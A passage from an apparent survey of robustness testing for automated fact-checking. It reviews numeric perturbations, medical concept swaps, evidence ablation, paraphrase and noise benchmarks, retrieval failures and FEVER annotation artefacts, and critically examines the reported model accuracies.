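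Adding a date can also change how annotators read the rest of a claim. They accepted "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" but could refute "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013", because he was dead by then.

### NumPert: six ways to change a number

For *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty used QuanTemp, a collection of real claims about numbers from fact-checking sites, each paired with evidence. They excluded claims with the verdict "conflicting", leaving 260 true and 604 false. They also removed summaries from the evidence so that models couldn't rely on them. A program found the numbers, and the researchers checked the altered claims by hand.

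Three of the six changes have a true and a false version. According to the labels, the other three always make a true claim false.

| Change | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false | True claims made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | "12" becomes "twelve" | "12" becomes "fifteen" | 213 |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars" | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1200 dollars" | 170 |
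| Range | "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 188 |
| Random number | None | "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 213 |
| Masking | None | "#" symbols replace the digits | 213 |
| Negative number | None | "4%" becomes "-4%" | 51 |

A claim with a changed number is labelled false whether the new number is higher or lower, which is correct only if the original number is read as exact. Aarnes and Setty also changed the numbers in false claims, which stayed false. They didn't try to turn false claims into true ones, because a claim can be false for reasons unrelated to its number.

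They tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, some both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the results for five models with no examples in the prompt. The second column gives the share of original true claims each model accepted, and the later columns give the share of false versions it rejected.

| Model | True originals | Words | Approximation | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
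|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 82.7% | 83.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 96.7% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 68.5% | 87.7% | 82.5% | 91.1% | 62.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 84.4% | 58.8% | 78.2% | 80.3% | 84.5% | 43.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% |

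GPT-4o mini accepted 93.0% of the true numbers written as words, the highest rate of any model. But it also accepted 43% of the false ones, so its score is high partly because it tends to answer "true".

The paper's abstract reports that leading proprietary systems lost up to 62% of their accuracy. This figure matches the 62-percentage-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash on masked claims when the prompt contained two examples. The model accepted 85.0% of the true originals but rejected only 22.9% of the masked versions. Other models lost more with the same prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 13.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 91.6% to 8.9%.

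The largest drops all come from masked claims, whose "false" label is questionable. The models often treated the masking symbols as a placeholder and filled in the number from the evidence. The negative percentages are also doubtful tests, because many models treated the minus sign as a typing error, as a human reader might.

Some models did badly even with those two types excluded. DeepSeek-R1-32B, run without reasoning and with two examples in the prompt, accepted 89.7% of the original true claims but rejected only 37.1% of the claims with false numbers written as words.

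The models may have missed the false number words partly because these were closer to the truth, so the results don't establish that number words confuse models more than ranges or approximations do. According to the paper's appendix, the program raised a number by just 10% before writing it in words, though some of the printed examples show larger changes. For false approximations, it multiplied the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5. A random replacement can be several times too large.

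In one case, the altered claim said that New York received "about" $13,200 in federal money for each COVID-19 case, while the figure in the evidence was $12,000. Gemini treated the difference as minor. The claim is labeled false, but the word "about" makes that label debatable.

Aarnes and Setty (2026) found similar strengths and weaknesses in GPT-5.4 Pro. The model rejected 93% of both false approximations and false ranges, and 86% of false number words, but only 39% of negative percentages.

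#### Examples in the prompt

Giving some models two ordinary examples, one true and one false, made them worse at detecting altered numbers. With the examples, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 92% of the true original claims, up from 87%, but rejected only 46% of the claims with false number words, down from 69%.

Aarnes and Setty also wrote a prompt with one altered claim of each type. They tried it on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for Gemini with extended reasoning:

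| Measure | No examples | Two ordinary examples | Six altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True originals accepted | 71.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% |
| True number words accepted | 71.8% | 76.5% | 63.4% |
| False number words rejected | 82.6% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Negative percentages rejected | 58.8% | 52.9% | 88.2% |
| Masked claims rejected | 16.9% | 16.0% | 26.3% |

All six altered examples were labelled "false". They helped Gemini reject false claims but also made it reject more true ones, so some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards answering "false". The large gain on negative percentages suggests that the model also learned to account for the minus sign. Qwen3-32B without reasoning improved most on masked claims, from 16% to 68%.

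#### Longer inputs and longer reasoning

According to the abstract, longer context generally reduces accuracy. The evidence is a comparison of the inputs and reasoning for right and wrong answers. When Gemini used reasoning, the total text was 15% longer on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The prompts were only 3% longer, but the reasoning was 38% longer. Qwen3-32B produced more than twice as much reasoning for wrong answers as for right ones.

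This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because the researchers didn't test the same claim with shorter and longer evidence, and difficult claims probably need more evidence and more reasoning. For one claim about 34,000 veterans, Qwen wrote nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning, in which the evidence's figure of 23,000 appeared 198 times. With the six altered examples in its prompt, it reached the right verdict in about 200 tokens.

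Another example of overthinking in the paper may be a labelling error. The claim is that young people took up more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities, and the evidence gives 1.1 million out of 2.5 million. Aarnes and Setty expected the verdict "false", but the claim as they quote it is literally true.

### KBIN: swapping medical concepts

Scientific claims are harder to falsify by swapping because choosing a replacement requires knowing which terms are related. In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) developed KBIN, a method that gets this knowledge from UMLS, a database that combines hundreds of medical vocabularies. They call the altered claims negations, although most are swaps.

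KBIN works in five steps:

1. A program finds the medical terms in a claim and links each one to a concept in UMLS.
2. It looks up the concept's siblings, which share a parent in the hierarchy, and keeps those of the same type, such as "clinical drug".
3. It ranks them by how similarly medical documents use them, and keeps the 20 closest.
4. It puts each concept's names into the claim, and the language model GPT-2 picks the most natural-sounding version for each concept.
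5. An entailment model chooses the version that contradicts the original most strongly.

UMLS also contains concepts expressed by verbs. In one claim about cell signalling, KBIN changed "prevents" to "accelerates".

Wright and colleagues compared KBIN with two other methods. The first replaces a term with a random term of the same type. The second removes keywords from a claim, has a language model fill the gaps, and keeps the most contradictory result. It comes from COVID-Fact, a dataset of claims about COVID-19 taken from Reddit. Expert annotators judged 100 negations from each method, in random order, assuming that the original claim was true.

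| Judgement | Random term | COVID-Fact method | KBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 83 | 83 | 93 |
| Definitely false | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Might be true | 81 | 64 | 75 |
| Definitely true | 1 | 9 | 3 |

KBIN did best, but only 15 of its 100 negations were definitely false. Most "might be true", which corresponds to "not enough information". We would expect this when relations allow several values. A protein that kills certain cells may also affect them in other ways, and evidence that one drug treats a disease doesn't show that a related drug doesn't. The final step picks the most contradictory of several candidates, but even that one may not contradict the original.

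The annotators compared each negation only with the original claim. In training, the evidence was the abstract of the cited paper, which might refute some negations that the claim neither supports nor refutes. But Wright and colleagues used the label "refuted" for every negation they paired with a cited abstract, and many of those labels are probably wrong. Even so, a verifier trained on the generated claims reached an F1 score of about 71 on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, compared with 77.7 for one trained on SciFact's own claims. Labels good enough for training may still be too unreliable for a test, where a correct verdict is counted as an error if the label is wrong.

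FactKG's substitutes, which come from distant parts of a knowledge graph, were far more reliable. KBIN chooses closely related substitutes, which make a claim more plausible but are also more likely to be other correct answers.

### Remembered facts and supplied evidence

A verifier can often reject a swapped claim without using the evidence. If someone changes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a language model can answer "refuted" from its training alone. The evidence also refutes the claim, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the evidence or its training.

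A swap can also create a conflict between the evidence and what a model learned in training. Suppose the evidence is a 2017 encyclopedia page that lists 62 known moons for Saturn. If "62" is changed to "274" in a claim based on that page, the evidence then refutes the claim. But astronomers have since raised the count to 274, so a model that relies on newer knowledge will answer "supported".

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed evidence to test whether models rely on memory. A model judged a FEVER claim and cited the sentences it used. The researchers then removed those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. Once no relevant evidence is left, the model should answer "not enough information".

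The table gives the share of claims for which each model returned the original correct verdict, calculated from the published scores. A lower share is better after the removals.

| Model | Full evidence | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |

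The figures after one removal may overstate the role of memory, because another sentence in the document may also have been enough to judge the claim. This is less likely after four removals, yet Llama still gave the original verdict for more than a quarter of the claims. Its internal activity had also moved closer to its pattern when judging claims without evidence.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on FEVER to 96.2%, but the fine-tuned model still kept the correct verdict for about 86% of claims after four removals. Memory may not be the only reason, since every training example had evidence that settled the claim and the model never had to answer "not enough information" in training. When Deng and colleagues added copies of the examples without the relevant evidence, the share of verdicts kept fell to almost zero, and accuracy on FEVER was still 95.7%. But this model was right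 on 74.9% of claims about climate, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when evidence contradicts their memory, which removing evidence doesn't show. They asked seven models for verdicts without evidence, then gave them evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false. DeepSeek-V3 kept its original verdict for 72% of the claims it had consistently judged correctly, compared with 40% for GPT-4o mini.

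Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps its verdict after the evidence is changed, because the verdict is still true in the real world. In a test like FEVER, where the supplied evidence decides the verdict, keeping it would usually be an error. Sun and colleagues' test also had only two verdicts, although changing a name in the evidence can leave a claim undecided.

Their results are easier to interpret for claims that a model had consistently judged wrongly, because accurate evidence should change its answer by either standard. GPT-4o mini corrected only 25% of these verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41%.

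The clearest sign that memory causes such errors comes from a related task, grading answers to questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told models to grade each answer against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference. On science questions, a random replacement of the same type reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and a plausible one reduced it from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost only about two percentage points with random replacements and one with plausible ones.

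Lee and colleagues then looked at questions where a model's own answer differed from the original reference. When they used the model's answer as the replacement, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the models could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. Lee and colleagues caution that their results don't directly establish the same failure in fact verification, where a model has to judge a claim instead of comparing two answers.

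## Paraphrases and other rewordings that keep the meaning

In a mutation test, two claims count as *paraphrases* if each entails the other. Paraphrases are true in exactly the same situations, so they have the same correct verdict whatever the evidence.

Many rewordings that an editor would accept do not meet this definition. The table compares several of them with "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals", where "two" means at least two.

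| Rewording | Relation to the original | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind won a pair of Olympic medals. | Paraphrase | None |
| Marta Lind is an Olympic medallist. | More general | She won exactly one medal |
| Marta Lind won medals at two Olympics. | More specific | She won both medals at her only Olympics |
| Marta Lind won two Olympic events. | More specific | She won a silver, a bronze and nothing else |
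| Marta Lind won only two Olympic medals. | More specific | She won three |
| Marta Lind owns two Olympic medals. | Neither | She won two and sold one |

Even "two-time Olympic medallist" is a paraphrase only if "two-time" counts medals and not Games.

A reworded claim can keep its verdict for one piece of evidence without being a paraphrase. For example, the evidence "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals in sailing" supports a claim with the same wording, but it also supports the less specific claim "Marta Lind is an Olympic medallist". Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, gave annotators a better test for doubtful cases, which was to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. By this test, "approximately 20% better" is not a paraphrase of "20% better". However, "our fantastic method" can replace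 "our method", because no evidence could show that a method isn't fantastic.

Software that rewrites claims can accidentally change their meaning. *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (2023) describes a program that made informal claims more formal and changed "thinnest" to "thin" in one of them. The evidence refuted the original claim but not the new one.

### What a changed or unchanged verdict shows

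If a verifier gives different verdicts for two paraphrases and the same evidence, at least one verdict is wrong, but the wording may not be the cause. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that their system sometimes gave different verdicts to identical requests. A tester should therefore run the original claim several times and count how often its verdict changes by chance.

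An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence, because a verifier that ignores the changed words will also pass. For example, a verifier that returns "supported" whenever the claim and the evidence share the words "Lind" and "Olympic" will accept both "a pair of Olympic medals" and "five Olympic medals". Qwen3-8B behaved much like this in the 2026 experiments by Aarnes and Setty, where it handled numbers written as words well but also accepted most of the random numbers. The remedy is to pair each paraphrase with an edit to the same words that changes the correct verdict.

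### FactEval: rewording and typing noise

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, altered the claims in a FEVER test set but left the evidence unchanged. The set has 9,999 claims, split equally among three verdicts. They tested BERT after training it on FEVER, and three language models they did not train on it: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They prompted these three models with either no examples or six, two for each verdict. They also tried asking Mistral and Gemma to think step by step, without giving examples.

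The benchmark has 16 kinds of change, which Mamta and Cocarascu divide into ten at word level and six at character level. For a paraphrase test, it matters more whether a change produces another proper sentence with the same meaning:

| Effect | Changes |
|---|---|
| Aims to keep the meaning in correct English | Contracting or expanding ("did not", "didn't"); writing numbers as words; replacing adjectives with synonyms; adding "and true is true" three times |
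| Disturbs the grammar or word order | Jumbling words; repeating a word; repeating the first quarter of the claim; making subject and verb disagree |
| Disturbs the spelling | Typos; phonetic spelling; swapping, repeating, inserting or deleting characters; using lookalike characters such as "ñ" for "n"; "leet" spelling such as "M3xican" |

The character-level changes are the last six in the bottom row. Some changes don't have the intended effect. Replacing an adjective turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard", and swapping characters changed the release year in another claim from 1997 to 1979. Llama and Gemma correctly answered "refuted" to the claim with the wrong year, but the benchmark counted their answers as errors.

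These are the accuracies for some of the changes. "Half" means the change affected 50% of the words or characters it could apply to.

| Change | Llama, no examples | Llama, six examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, six examples | Gemma, no examples | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 66.6% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| Contractions | 47.6% | 63.3% | 70.3% | 81.9% | 75.7% | 81.4% |
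| Numbers as words | 47.2% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Synonyms | 46.8% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 81.2% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| "And true is true" | 44.7% | 41.2% | 66.5% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 80.3% |
| Jumbled words | 35.7% | 48.7% | 60.3% | 59.9% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| Typos | 44.2% | 59.0% | 67.0% | 78.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Swapped characters | 39.1% | 47.6% | 65.7% | 74.6% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Lookalikes, half | 47.5% | 51.2% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
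| Leet, half | 37.5% | 38.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 50.9% | 48.7% |

Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that the models are brittle to small changes. Mistral and Gemma are brittle mainly to noise. Mistral with six examples lost about two points on contractions but 41 on leet. Llama had the clearest failure on a change that keeps the meaning, losing 25 points when the claim ended with "and true is true", though few people write like that.

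Step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy on the original claims from 72.7% to 81.1%, but it also increased the model's loss on contractions from two points to five. The benchmark's scores for Gemma are hard to interpret because the main results show 77.4% without examples and 61.3% with them, while the results for subgroups of claims imply roughly the reverse.

The accuracy losses on ordinary rewordings may also be overstated. Contracting words, expanding contractions and writing out numbers affect different claims, yet the three accuracies are within half a point of each other in every setting except Gemma without examples. This suggests that something common to all the altered sets, perhaps the way the software processed the text, caused part of the loss.

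Training BERT on altered claims raised its accuracy on claims with the heaviest leet from 48.7% to 77.1%, with little loss on the original claims. The training made no difference on claims with swapped characters. None of the 16 changes rewrites a whole sentence, so FactEval mostly tests tolerance to noise, though a few of the changes are paraphrases.

#### Four kinds of subgroup

FactEval also compares accuracy on subgroups of the unaltered claims. Mamta and Cocarascu grouped the claims by the gender, nationality and ethnicity of the people mentioned, by whether they contained dates, by positive or negative sentiment, and by whether they named a person, a place or an organisation.

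Without examples, Llama judged 36.6% of claims about Mexicans correctly, compared with 61.9% of those about Indians. But the percentages for Mexicans are consistent with a group of only 41 claims, in which a single claim would change the score by more than two points. Llama and Mistral did better on claims without dates, while Gemma did so only when told to think step by step. Without examples, Mistral scored 75.6% on positive claims and 66.2% on negative ones. Llama did slightly better on claims that named places than on those that named people or organisations.

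Each subgroup contains different claims, which may be easier or harder for other reasons. Comparing subgroups can show where a verifier does badly, but unlike mutating a claim, it doesn't isolate the cause.

### Whole-sentence paraphrases in 2026

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested whole-sentence rewording for comparison with their main subject, persuasive language. The language model Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased each claim or made it more informal. A translation model also translated each claim into German and back. They trained three verifiers to answer true or false, once with the correct evidence supplied and once with the claim alone. These are the accuracies on FEVER:

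| Claim | RoBERTa, evidence | Llama 3 8B, evidence | Mistral 7B, evidence | RoBERTa, claim only | Llama 3 8B, claim only | Mistral 7B, claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrased | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 75.7% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Translated and back | 92.2% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| More informal | 90.1% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 81.5% |

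Paraphrasing lowered scores by three to four points for models given evidence and by four to six points for models without it. We would expect the larger drop without evidence, because a claim-only model can use only the claim's wording. On the longer claims of FEVEROUS, paraphrasing lowered the scores of verifiers with evidence by about one point or less.

Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Leite and colleagues checked samples of the persuasive claims by hand, but not samples of the paraphrases. The paraphrases were on average two tokens shorter than the originals and may have lost details.

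A small change in accuracy can also hide a larger number of changed verdicts, because verdicts that become right cancel out those that become wrong. Wu and colleagues counted the changed verdicts directly, using claims from scientific papers. They paired each claim with two tables or figures, one that supports it and an altered one that refutes it. A separate language model rewrote the claims in several ways, such as correcting the grammar or making them more convincing to reviewers. Eleven open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters then judged each claim ten times, and the majority answer was the verdict.

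Few of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant, but between 2.4% and 16.8% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, the evidence and the kind of rewriting. When the rewriting only corrected the grammar, Qwen3-VL-32B's F1 score fell only from 0.805 to 0.800, yet 6% of its verdicts on supported claims and 7% on refuted ones changed.

Not all of these changes are errors of consistency. Annotators checked four of the seven kinds of rewriting, and in 81.8% of their judgements the meaning had stayed the same. For claims rewritten to impress reviewers, this fell to 74.5%. When a claim that a language model "excelled" in writing was rewritten to say that it "attains peak performance" on writing tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its verdict from "supported" to "refuted". The new claim is stronger, since a model can excel without having the best score, so the change of verdict may have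 been justified. Adding cautious words also shifted the models' confidence, but such words often make a claim less precise.

### When rewording defeats the search

In a system that finds its own evidence, a paraphrase can change the verdict even if the verifier makes no mistake. Suppose someone rewords the claim about Lind as "Lind's got a couple of medals from the Games". A search that ranks pages by shared words may no longer find the sentence about sailing. If the pages it finds don't mention her medals, "not enough information" is the correct verdict for that evidence, even though Wikipedia supports the claim.

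Informal wording has caused large losses of this kind. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a paper on checking claims in conversations, cites a 2021 experiment in which Kim and colleagues (a different team from FactKG's) made FEVER claims more colloquial. The share of relevant pages that the search found fell from 90.0% to 72.2%.

Such losses matter because verdicts depend heavily on the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher with evidence chosen by annotators than with retrieved evidence, though they didn't reword claims.

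In the 2023 experiments on dialogue, rewriting claims improved document retrieval but worsened sentence selection and the final verdicts. A system could avoid some of this harm by searching with the rewritten claim and judging the original.

### When Claims Evolve: matching edited claims to fact-checks

False claims often reappear online in edited form after someone has debunked them. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could still match an edited claim to the existing fact-check. This is purely a search task, so the software gives no verdict on the claim.

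The researchers used six kinds of edit seen in real misinformation: changes to capital letters, typos and slang, negation, replaced names, rewriting by a language model, and changes of dialect. A simple program changed the capitals. For the other edits, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each claim and then, given a second prompt, discarded those that were unnatural or no longer matched the fact-check. For most kinds of edit, the researchers then used one lightly edited version and one heavily edited version.

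Three of the researchers checked 60 of the edited claims, covering typos, replaced names and dialect. GPT-4o had made the intended edit in 96.7% of them. It had also filtered the edited claims for validity. The researchers judged every claim it had accepted to be valid, but it had accepted only about 56% of the claims they considered valid.

Magomere and colleagues count a rewording as valid if the same fact-check still helps, a looser standard than mutual entailment. They allow "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to become "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" because a fact-checker would use the same article for both, but a verifier would have to judge the two claims separately.

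Most of the search models convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for fact-checks with similar embeddings. The score is 1 if the right fact-check comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on down to twentieth place. The table shows the change in the average score, multiplied by 100, on a set of 202 tweets. BM25 searches by keywords, and the other three models use embeddings.

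| Edit | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rewriting by GPT-4o | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican Patois | −6.7 | −7.5 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −5.0 | −8.5 | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| Many typos and slang | −15.0 | −8.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Single negation | +0.5 | +0.2 | −27.2 | −0.5 |

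Rewriting by GPT-4o is the edit closest to ordinary paraphrasing, and it reduced performance almost not at all. It may even help by tidying up a messy tweet. NV-Embed-v2, based on a 7-billion-parameter language model, lost little performance on any edit, but it is slower and needs more storage than the smaller models.

A second model that reordered the top 50 results recovered only part of the losses. After reordering, all-mpnet-base-v2 was still 6.3 points worse on Nigerian Pidgin than on the original claims.

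Magomere and colleagues tried three remedies on that model. They trained it on pairs of claims and fact-checks, trained it to give original and edited claims similar embeddings, and had GPT-4o put each claim into a standard form before the search. According to the abstract, the remedies improved performance by up to 17 percentage points on familiar data and up to 10 on new data. Some published gains are larger. With all three remedies, for example, the score on claims with replaced names rose from 0.66 to 0.89.

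Much of that gain came from better matching in general, since the score on the unedited versions of those claims also rose, from 0.76 to 0.89. But the gap between edited and unedited claims disappeared. The new data consisted of 721 unedited claims, mostly from fact-checkers' tip lines. Training on claim and fact-check pairs plus the standard form worked best on these claims, raising the score from 0.53 to 0.62.

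### Fixing the evidence to find the fault

A tester can separate search errors from judging errors by running each pair of paraphrases twice, first with the same evidence for both wordings and then with the system searching separately for each.

| Verdicts with the same evidence | Verdicts with separate searches | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None found |
| Same | Different | The search |
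| Different | Different | The verifier, and possibly the search |
| Different | Same | The verifier, with different evidence hiding the error |

If a paraphrase seems to change the verdict because the search found different evidence, the tester can run the original claim with the evidence found for the paraphrase. If the original claim's verdict changes too, the evidence is the cause. When a test gives both wordings the same evidence, that evidence should be enough to settle the claim. Otherwise, a verifier could pass by answering "not enough information" both times.

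Pavlíček and colleagues used a similar method without rewording the claims. They checked 293 claims with the same 9-billion-parameter model, first against small collections of annotated evidence and then against full collections, such as one of about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With a single search, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower on the full collections.

Even so, the system can answer "not enough information" when the search has succeeded. With the small collections, it gave this answer for 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model had received all the evidence it needed. In 15 of those 33, the model chose neither "supported" nor "refuted". In the other 18, it chose one of the two, but the program's automatic checks replaced its answer.

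One of the 18 was a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model selected the right sentence and its reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". To locate an error like this, a tester has to save the model's own verdict as well as the evidence and the system's final answer.

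## Cues that mutation leaves in the claims

An annotator who has to make "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals" false might write "Marta Lind failed to win an Olympic medal". People rarely use "failed to" when reporting a fact, so the phrase suggests that someone has altered the claim. In FEVER, that is often enough to guess the verdict. Annotators based the unmutated claims on Wikipedia, which should support nearly all of them, so nearly all the refuted claims must be mutations. Any phrasing that annotators habitually used when mutating claims can therefore become a surface cue for "refuted".

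### Judging claims without evidence

A claim-only baseline measures how well a model can predict verdicts from the wording of claims alone. Researchers train a classifier on claims and their verdicts, without the evidence, and compare its accuracy with guessing. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER in 2019 with BERT, which classified 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. BERT's score was only about eight points below that of NSMN, the leading verifier from a competition on FEVER, which did receive evidence.

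They considered two explanations. BERT might have learned cues in the wording, or it might have known the facts already, since its earlier training included Wikipedia.

To find the cues, they used *local mutual information* (LMI), which is high for phrases that are both common and strongly associated with a verdict. For a phrase w and a verdict l, it is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

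Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are occurrences of w in claims with verdict l. The term p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in those claims, and p(l) is the share we would expect if the phrase and the verdict were unrelated. Ranking phrases by p(l | w) alone would favour rare ones, because a phrase that occurs only once has p(l | w) = 1 for the verdict of the claim it appears in.

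These are eight of the ten two-word phrases with the highest LMI for "refuted" in FEVER's training set:

| Phrase | LMI, in millionths | Share in refuted claims, training set | Share in refuted claims, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
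| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |

"Yet to" predicts the verdict more reliably than "did not" but has half the LMI because it is less common. Most of the phrases don't contain "not". Annotators had trouble negating claims without that word, and the screen discouraged them from using it, so they may have relied on a few stock alternatives that indicated the verdict just as clearly.

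To test the other explanation, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, an older classifier that represents each word as an embedding. One version started with GloVe embeddings, which are learned from large amounts of text and so reflect some knowledge of the world. The other started with random embeddings. Without evidence, the GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version scored 54.1%, which is still about 21 points above guessing. World knowledge from GloVe therefore added only about three points.

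Cues are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the score. But GloVe encodes far less knowledge than a modern language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a model could answer from memory.

### Many weak cues

Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion, that FEVER is "somewhat free of superficial artefacts". They examined 14,320 words and two-word phrases in samples with equal numbers of each verdict. For each one, they calculated three quantities:

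- *Coverage* is the share of claims that contain it.
- *Productivity* is the share of those claims that have its most common verdict.
- *Utility* is productivity minus the one-third that guessing would give.

"Not" had a productivity of 86% and "only" 90%, but each appeared in just 4% of claims. In an earlier dataset of arguments, "not" appeared in 64% of the examples but predicted the right answer only 61% of the time. Schulte and colleagues also devised an information-based measure that weights each pattern by how often it occurs. Its top patterns for FEVER included "only", "not" and "incapable", similar to the LMI list.

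Multiplying a cue's utility by its coverage gives the accuracy it adds to guessing, which helps reconcile the two studies. "Not" and "only" each add about two percentage points, and roughly one refuted claim in ten contains "not". Even if no claim contained both words, a classifier that used just these two would score about 38%, far below BERT's 61.7%.

BERT must therefore have combined many weaker signals, possibly with some knowledge of the facts. Some of these signals would be hard to spot by reading the claims. In the balanced samples, for example, 53% of claims containing "to" were refuted and 49% of those containing "and" were supported. Checking only for a few telltale words could miss most of the problem, so training a claim-only baseline is safer.

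### The symmetric test

Schuster and colleagues built Symmetric FEVER by taking a claim and a piece of evidence from FEVER and writing a second of each. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs.

In their example, the original claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. The original evidence, that Williams belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, refutes it.

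| Claim | Evidence: he belonged to the gang | Evidence: he was born in Havana and never left Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| He stayed in Cuba his whole life. | Refuted | Supported |
| He moved from Cuba to California at 15. | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a classifier that sees only the claims gets exactly half the pairs right. A classifier that sees only the evidence also gets exactly half right.

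The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 original ones. Schuster and colleagues left out "not enough information" because they considered such cases easy to generate. They tested three verifiers trained on FEVER, including ESIM, a neural network that is older than BERT:

| Verifier | FEVER development set, supported and refuted claims | New pairs in the symmetric set |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
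| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Scores this close to 50% do not necessarily mean that the verifiers were barely using the evidence. The second column leaves out the 239 original pairs, and without them a claim-only classifier no longer scores 50%. Suppose it judges a share *a* of the original claims correctly. When a claim's evidence changes, the correct verdict reverses, so the classifier is right on only 1 − *a* of these pairs. Each new claim appears in two of the new pairs with opposite verdicts, so the classifier gets one of the two right. It therefore scores (2 − *a*)/3 on the new pairs. If it was right about every original claim, it would score 33%.

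NSMN was in that situation because Schuster and colleagues chose the original pairs from those it had judged correctly. It would have scored 33% on the new pairs without using evidence, so its score of 58.7% shows that it used the evidence for many of them. Its score over all four pairs works out to about 69%.

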